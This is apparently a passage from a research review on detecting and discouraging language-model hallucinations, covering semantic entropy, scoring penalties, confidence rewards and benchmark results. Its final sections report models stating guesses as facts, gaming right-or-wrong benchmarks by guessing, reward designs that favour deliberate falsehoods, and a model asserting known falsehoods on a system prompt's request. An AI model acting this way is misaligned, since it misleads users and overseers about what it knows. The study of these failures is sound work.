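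Semantic entropy is less useful for detecting popular misconceptions, since models trained on similar text may share them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, which targets such misconceptions. Semantic entropy scored only 0.58, while probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92. The average entropy was 0.12 for wrong answers and 0.06 for right ones, so the models usually gave the same answer each time, whether it was right or wrong.

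Post-training seems to turn many inconsistent errors into consistent ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five models on about 22,000 factual questions. It counted an error as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B made 38 such errors and the tuned version made 596. Across the five models, confident errors increased 10-fold to 35-fold. When the researchers sampled the tuned models again on these questions, 68% of the confident errors came back as the same wrong answer.

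This fits the finding that base models are often semantically calibrated while post-trained ones are overconfident. Yu and colleagues suggest that rewarding correctness is one cause of the overconfidence. Such a reward gives every wrong answer a score of zero, whether or not the wrong answers agree with one another, so it doesn't discourage a model from settling on one wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy scored 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on tuned ones. The 0.51 is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' scores of 0.70 to 0.84, or with Farquhar and colleagues' results for chat models. Huang and colleagues give it while discussing confident errors, so it probably reflects those more than errors in general. Semantic entropy still works on many tuned models, but it works best on errors that a low token probability might have revealed anyway.

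### Questions with several right answers

Semantic entropy can also be high when every sampled answer is correct. A model asked ten times to name a French city might give ten different cities, such as Lyon, Nantes and Lille. Its semantic entropy would be 2.30, the same as for ten different guesses at an unknown birthday, of which at most one is right.

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real variety in the outcomes, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A valid criticism of semantic entropy is that it combines both kinds in one number. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate them, but describe doing so as a possible extension of the method. *Semantic Energy* (2025) goes too far when it argues that semantic entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty. A model that guesses a birthday at random does so for lack of knowledge, and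 semantic entropy detects it.

The usual benchmarks don't reveal this problem because nearly all their questions have one right answer. Users' questions often have several, because they ask for an example or are ambiguous, as when two people share a name. One way to avoid the problem is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each answer. "Is Lyon a city in France?" has a single right answer, so disagreement among the model's responses is a sign of doubt.

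### Mistakes in grouping

The entropy is only as accurate as the grouping. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their groupings by hand and found that the entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. If ten answers all mean the same thing but the model puts one of them in a separate group, that single mistake raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which LLaMA 2, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The exact date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the exact date, so the software put the answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. The grouping followed the rule, but the rule is too strict for a user who only wants the year.

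The grouping method also assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, A matches C. Yu and colleagues note that a judge's verdicts may not be transitive. The entropy can then depend on the order of the answers. Suppose a judge treats population figures as equivalent if they differ by 50 or less, and the answers are 1,900, 1,950 and 2,000. If 1,950 comes first, both other answers match it and the entropy is 0. If 1,900 comes first, 1,950 joins its group but 2,000 starts a new one, and the entropy is 0.64.

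*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* fixed a bug in Farquhar and colleagues' published code that sometimes put two identical strings in different groups, because the entailment model didn't always judge that a sentence entails itself.

All of these mistakes raise the entropy of good answers. The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it makes a confabulation look like agreement, as when a judge treats KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D as the same answer.

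### Claims that follow a falsehood

Semantic entropy may also miss errors that snowball from earlier ones. Chakrabarti compared the first unsupported claim in an answer with unsupported claims that came directly after another one. In four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the later claims had 28 to 34% lower semantic entropy on average. In the largest model, the average fell from 0.26 to 0.17. There were 10,900 of these later claims and 2,858 first ones, so the signal was weaker for most of the unsupported claims. The later claims were more numerous partly because an answer can have only one first unsupported claim.

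Chakrabarti attributes this result to the model regaining confidence soon after it writes a falsehood, so that detectors relying on the model's own uncertainty stop signaling an error. That may be true of the next-token probabilities within the answer, but it doesn't explain the result well. For the test, the model generated 25 new answers, each starting from the original prompt rather than continuing the earlier answer, so they need not repeat its falsehood.

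The way the test scored those answers suggests another explanation for the drop in entropy. For each claim, a judge decided whether each of the 25 answers entailed it, contradicted it or was neutral, and the score was the entropy over these three verdicts. An answer that never mentions the subject of the claim counts as neutral. If nearly all the answers are neutral, the entropy is close to zero, even if the model would give 25 different answers when asked directly about that subject. Claims that follow a falsehood are often details about something the model has just invented, which few other answers would mention. The drop may therefore show only that these claims are unusual.

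The comparison also left out supported claims. If their entropy falls by a similar amount later in an answer, semantic entropy might separate true claims from false ones as well there as it does earlier. Chakrabarti doesn't claim to have measured detection accuracy and leaves a direct comparison of detectors over the course of an answer to future work.

Semantic entropy should depend heavily on where the samples begin. In the earlier example of two women with the same name, the lawyer from Leeds had a probability of 0.7 and the chemist from York 0.3. If the samples begin after the model has written "York", the semantic entropy of her profession is zero. Fresh answers to "What was her profession?" would split 70 to 30, with an entropy of 0.61.

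Farquhar and colleagues' method of turning claims into questions has this advantage, because the model answers without seeing the original text. But the wording of a question can still repeat a falsehood from that text. If the biography later mentions a prize the chemist never won, the question "In what year did she win the prize?" assumes that she won it, and the model may give the same false year each time.

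## Training models to assert only what they can support

Semantic entropy can show that a claim is doubtful, but this helps a reader only if the software withholds the answer or the model declines or hedges. Many models have usable information about their own uncertainty and still state guesses as facts, partly because of how developers score them.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

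Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1/365 to each date as someone's birthday. A guess earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is better whatever probabilities the model assigns. If the grader accepts at least one of the plausible answers and gives abstentions nothing, some answer has a chance above zero of earning the point, so giving that answer scores higher on average than abstaining.

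Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams. Students later learn outside school that admitting doubt can be useful, but developers keep giving models exam-style tests. A model that never bluffs will score lower on these tests than an otherwise identical model that always guesses when unsure.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten evaluations used by popular leaderboards and finds only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may score "I don't know" below an answer with hallucinations, because its grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 points out of 10 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

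SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models show how this affects rankings. The o4-mini model answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it made almost four times as many errors. Developers use such scores to choose training data, designs and finished models, so they can encourage guessing even if nobody intends it.

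### What a wrong answer should cost

A benchmark can discourage guessing by subtracting points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If an answer has a chance p of being right, it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L,

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the benchmark should set

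L = t/(1 − t).

Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. With a penalty of 3, an answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

Awarding t points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one creates the same incentive as penalizing wrong answers, but without negative scores. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the equivalent penalty scheme, with scores of 0, 1 and −t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues prefer giving credit for abstaining because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

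Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state its penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. If a benchmark hides its penalty, a model can lose points merely for answering as if the penalty were different.

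### Telling four models the price of an error

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each model with and without a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the software returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know".

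They first asked the questions without mentioning any scoring rule, then repeated them with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table shows the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Penalty 0, not stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
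| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The score with no penalty is accuracy. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers, so the check cut Gemini's error rate from about 28% to 9%. But it also cut Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

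Stating the penalty changed the models' behaviour even without the check. Grok 4's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when its prompt included a statement that errors carried no penalty, so it had been abstaining on many questions it could answer correctly. The same instruction put GPT-5-mini slightly ahead of o4-mini on accuracy, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

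At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering nothing. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models mostly abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough, which shows that they were overconfident. The check improved their scores at these penalties too.

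Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics encourage developers to adopt the check at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker support than it looks, because the procedure there was different. When the model's two answers differed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining. The check also raised every model's score at an unstated penalty of 1, so much of the change in incentive comes from having a penalty at all. The main advantage of stating the penalty is that a single model can then guess only when guessing is harmless.

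Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty. A model could learn to respond well to stated penalties and still guess in ordinary conversation.

### Rewarding "I don't know" during training

Developers can use the same scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). It suggests a λ of 1 for homework help, which sets the threshold at 50%, and a λ of 100 for medical diagnosis, which sets it at about 99%.

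*TruthRL* (2025) explains why a reward with only two levels cannot teach this distinction. A common training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a model writes eight answers, of which six are wrong and two say "I don't know". If every answer that isn't right gets −1, all eight rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. If abstentions get 0 instead, the average is −0.75. The abstentions are 0.75 above it and the wrong answers 0.25 below, so training makes the model more likely to abstain.

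Such training can make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when many groups of sampled answers contain only errors and abstentions. For instance, if a model solves a problem on one attempt in 20, a group of eight attempts contains no right answer 66% of the time, and training then favours "I don't know". Once all eight answers are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing more from the question. *KARL* found that the trap can stop accuracy from improving and even reduce it. The harm is greatest on problems that the model could have learned to solve with practice, since practice can't teach it a fact it has never seen, such as a person's birthday.

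*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports the effects of training that encouraged a model to express uncertainty instead of giving wrong answers. Afterward, the model declined 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a factual test, and 27.5% in GPQA, a science test. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% of its earlier value, so most of the PopQA questions it declined must have been ones it would have got wrong. But some users would have wanted the correct answers it no longer gave, even with a warning.

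### Scoring a stated probability

A model that can only answer or abstain has no way to show how sure it is. A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster most, on average, for stating the real probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use one of the best known, the Brier score, to train models. The model gives an answer and then its confidence q, and it receives

reward = c − (q − c)²,

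where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness, and the second penalises the squared gap between confidence and outcome.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows the reward for four levels of stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
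| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Honest confidence earns the most. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when q equals p, which leaves p². Because p² grows with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties, so in principle adding the confidence term doesn't reduce accuracy.

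The correctness term is essential because the Brier penalty alone would train models to favour deliberately false answers. An answer with an honest stated confidence of 60% would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately false answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0. Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding only accurate confidence encourages this behaviour.

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty has no upper limit and can outweigh the point for correctness. If it replaced the Brier penalty, an answer given with an honest 60% confidence would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, which is again worse than the 0 earned by a deliberate falsehood given with 0% confidence. This happens whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

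### From one threshold to every threshold

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, connect stated confidence to the rule for abstaining. Suppose many readers use the same model, and each acts on an answer only if its stated confidence s is at least the reader's own threshold t. A wrong answer costs that reader t/(1 − t). Averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1, the benefit is s for a right answer and

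s + ln(1 − s)

for a wrong one. The average benefit is greatest when s equals the real chance p, so this is another proper scoring rule. A model that doesn't know what is at stake for its readers serves them best by stating its real confidence and letting them decide.

This score also favours the likelier answer without a separate correctness term. An answer given with an honest confidence of 60% scores 0.23 on average, while a deliberately false answer given with 0% confidence scores 0. Wu and colleagues use the score to evaluate models, not to train them.

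All twelve models tested scored below zero on SimpleQA. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4o got 11.7% of the answers right and scored −5.06, about as bad as if it had stated 99.9% confidence in every wrong answer. These models are now old, and their scores depended on how the question was asked. Asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each reduced overconfidence, and so did adjusting the stated confidence using questions with known answers.

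### What the confidence reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
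|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model's large errors are in its stated confidence, so they don't contradict the evidence that base models are semantically calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found stated confidence to be unreliable in base models.

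A second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, had calibration errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. The new reward improved calibration only slightly over this alternative, but it needs one model instead of two. Weighting each sampled answer's vote by its stated confidence also gave higher accuracy than counting all answers equally.

Prompting alone reduced error much less than training did. When the researchers asked the correctness-only model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

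Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar questions. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true, so its confidence in them added up to more than 100%.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) retested the method on other models and found that it can reduce accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 59.5% on mathematics when the reward covered only correctness, but 52.1% when the Brier score was added. Two Qwen models lost about two points or less. The theorem describes only the best possible outcome, and training can fall short of it.

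Lee and Lee therefore ask the model for a second confidence value, this one for its reasoning. The reward falls with the squared gap between the two values when the answer is right, and with the square of the model's confidence in its reasoning when the answer is wrong. This brought the Llama model's accuracy back up to 56.7% and lowered its calibration error on unfamiliar tasks from 0.28 to 0.19.

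As a side effect, the extra terms make the reward an improper scoring rule. If both terms have a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating about 48% confidence. This may partly explain why the method helps on unfamiliar tasks, where models are usually overconfident, but it would be a drawback for a model that was already calibrated.

### Rewarding agreement among right answers

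Yu and colleagues object to stated confidence itself. They trained a Llama model with the reward of Damani and colleagues and found that it often stated different confidence in answers with the same meaning. They therefore dropped the stated number and tried to make agreement among the model's sampled answers a better sign of correctness. For each answer in a group, the reward is

c + λ × [c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − a)],

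where a is the share of the other answers with the same meaning. A right answer earns more if others agree with it, and a wrong answer earns more if they don't.

Suppose eight answers name the city where a treaty was signed. Three correctly name Vienna, four name Prague and one names Berlin. With λ = 1, each Vienna answer earns 1 + 2/7 = 1.29. Each Prague answer agrees with three of the other seven and earns 0.57, while the Berlin answer earns 1. Training therefore favours Vienna most and, unlike a reward for correctness alone, discourages agreement among the wrong answers.

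Yu and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them on four sets of questions. The average calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.11 in Llama, from 0.26 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.20 to 0.13 in Mistral. Training on correctness alone gave errors of 0.19, 0.26 and 0.21, respectively, and average accuracy under the two kinds of training differed by no more than two percentage points. The comparison with methods that state confidence is less even, because Yu and colleagues used 16 sampled answers per question to measure agreement but only one answer for those methods.

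A reward for agreement can also reinforce errors if it ignores correctness. If 45% of a model's answers share one wrong meaning and 40% are right, rewarding agreement alone will push the model towards the error. Yu and colleagues avoid this by using an answer key, but the problem recurs if the key contains a popular misconception. Their method also cannot be applied directly to questions without a known answer.

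Even with an answer key, the balance between the two parts of the reward matters. When Yu and colleagues removed the correctness term, Llama's accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples, because a model can earn a high reward by giving many different wrong answers. In the full version, λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. An answer that matches no other earns 1 if it is right and λ if it is wrong, so by the end of training the wrong one earns more. Yu and colleagues raise λ late because right answers should be common by then, but on the hardest questions they may still be rare.

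A model trained this way may still state a guess flatly, because the training doesn't make individual answers express more doubt. The software has to sample more answers to detect the guess, and it can then withhold the doubtful ones. When Yu and colleagues ranked questions by confidence to decide which answers to withhold, their method did best on average for all three models.

They also tested Rewarding Doubt, an earlier method that rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately but not for answering correctly. The Mistral model trained this way declined 34.5% of HotpotQA questions, and its accuracy on web-search questions fell from 38% to 18%. Damani and colleagues had warned about this kind of loss, though declining a question is more honest than deliberately giving a false answer.

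### Hedges that a reader can use

A biography contains many claims, so a single confidence value at the end would be of little use for judging any one of them. In 2024, Neil Band and colleagues at Stanford University first taught a model to include phrases such as "I estimate a 70% chance" in longer texts. A second language model, standing in for a reader, then used each text to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The researchers rewarded the first model according to how well those probabilities matched the right answer, as measured by a proper scoring rule.

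If the text says that a treaty was probably signed in Vienna, the reader might assign Vienna a 70% probability. The writer does best if claims worded this way are true about 70% of the time. The writer also has a reason to include useful facts, because a vague text leaves the reader guessing. Damani and colleagues describe related work in which the reward also depends on how confident a listener model infers the speaker to be.

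This kind of hedging can preserve information that an answer of "I don't know" would leave out. But the method calibrates the text for a simulated reader, so a real reader who skips over "probably" will still come away too confident.

### Borrowing confidence from the base model

Base models are often better calibrated than their post-trained versions, so several methods use the base model to correct the post-trained version's confidence. Suppose that on a multiple-choice question with four options, the base model gives A a probability of 0.70 and each other option 0.10, while the post-trained model gives A 0.97 and each other option 0.01. Dividing the post-trained model's logits by a temperature of 2.35 lowers its probability for A to 0.70 without changing its answer.

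Developers fit one temperature to many questions by making the post-trained model's distributions as similar as possible to the base model's. This doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it can go wrong where the models disagree. If the base model gives A only 0.10, no temperature can bring the post-trained model's 0.97 down that far, because even a completely flat distribution over four options gives each one 0.25. The fit would then push the temperature as high as it could go. An earlier method, DACA, therefore uses only questions on which both models choose the same option.

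*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that this discards a lot of data, since the typical pair of models disagreed on 29% of questions from a medical exam set and 47% from a mathematics set. The paper's method keeps these questions but gives them less weight when the base model and other pretrained models offer little support for the post-trained model's answer. Across 12 models, this reduced the average calibration error on the medical questions from 6.7 to 5.1 percentage points. For Gemma 3 27B, the error was 30.1 points before any correction, 3.9 with DACA and 3.1 with the new method.

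*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of a base model and its post-trained version across their layers. When the two chose the same answer, their predictions were similar through most of the layers, but the post-trained version ended up more confident. When they chose different answers, their predictions separated sharply at one intermediate layer. Using this information to fit a better temperature cut the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8 to 2.9 points and that of Qwen2.5 14B from 16.7 to 2.4. Fitting the temperature with known answers gave errors of 1.5 and 2.3 points.

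Like Kadavath and colleagues' experiments with temperature, these results suggest that post-training leaves much of the information in a model's confidence intact. But both studies used multiple-choice or other fixed-label tasks rather than open questions. The method doesn't change any answers, so it makes a model more honest only if someone shows the corrected confidence to the reader or uses it to withhold answers. Outsiders often can't apply it to commercial models because companies rarely release the base versions.

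### How often current models err and abstain

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis updated in October 2026, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains (a penalty of 1). Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

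The published figures are enough to estimate how Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 reached their scores. The last column shows the same answers scored with a penalty of 3.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |

Fable gives more right answers than Carbon, but it also makes more than four times as many errors. Fable is the better choice if the penalty for an error is less than about half the credit for a right answer; otherwise Carbon is. This assumes that neither model changes its behaviour when told the penalty, which the experiment by Kalai and colleagues suggests is unlikely.

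Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. This rate is 11% for Carbon and about 69% for Fable, calculated from the figures in the table. When Fable fails to give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of declining. Because the rate excludes right answers, 69% is not the share of all Fable's answers that are false.

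A low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model useful. Before the October update, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%. A model this small can achieve such a rate by declining almost every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few.

Models have improved greatly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. The October 2026 version removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so a rise to 54 understates the progress. The questions are still difficult, and the rates are a poor guide to how often models err in everyday use.

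Newer models don't always abstain more. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, this suggests that the additional answers were wrong about as often as they were right. They would help in a quiz without penalties, but not in a setting where a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

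### Calibration does not rule out deception

A model's stated confidence can differ from its actual confidence. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately addresses this directly, but only on questions like those in training. A model may learn to give a sensible percentage when asked for one and still write an unhedged paragraph otherwise.

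Low calibration error doesn't mean a model is truthful. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can answer every question wrongly, always state 0% confidence, and have no calibration error. A model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has the largest possible calibration error, although it never hallucinates.

Even a model that lies deliberately can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model knows ten facts for certain, but states nine correctly, lies about the tenth, and claims 90% confidence each time. Exactly 90% of its statements are true, so its calibration is perfect. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, it would receive an average of 0.81 per answer, compared with 1 for telling the truth with full confidence. A proper scoring rule is therefore a better safeguard in training than a low calibration error.

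But it can only discourage lies on questions that someone scores against a correct answer. A model may also lie because an instruction tells it to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert claims it knew were false when the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) asked it to and it judged the harm to be low. Better confidence estimates would not prevent this, because the model already knows the claims are false. To detect such lies, researchers have to compare what a model says under pressure with what it says in a neutral setting, as Ren and colleagues did in the MASK benchmark.
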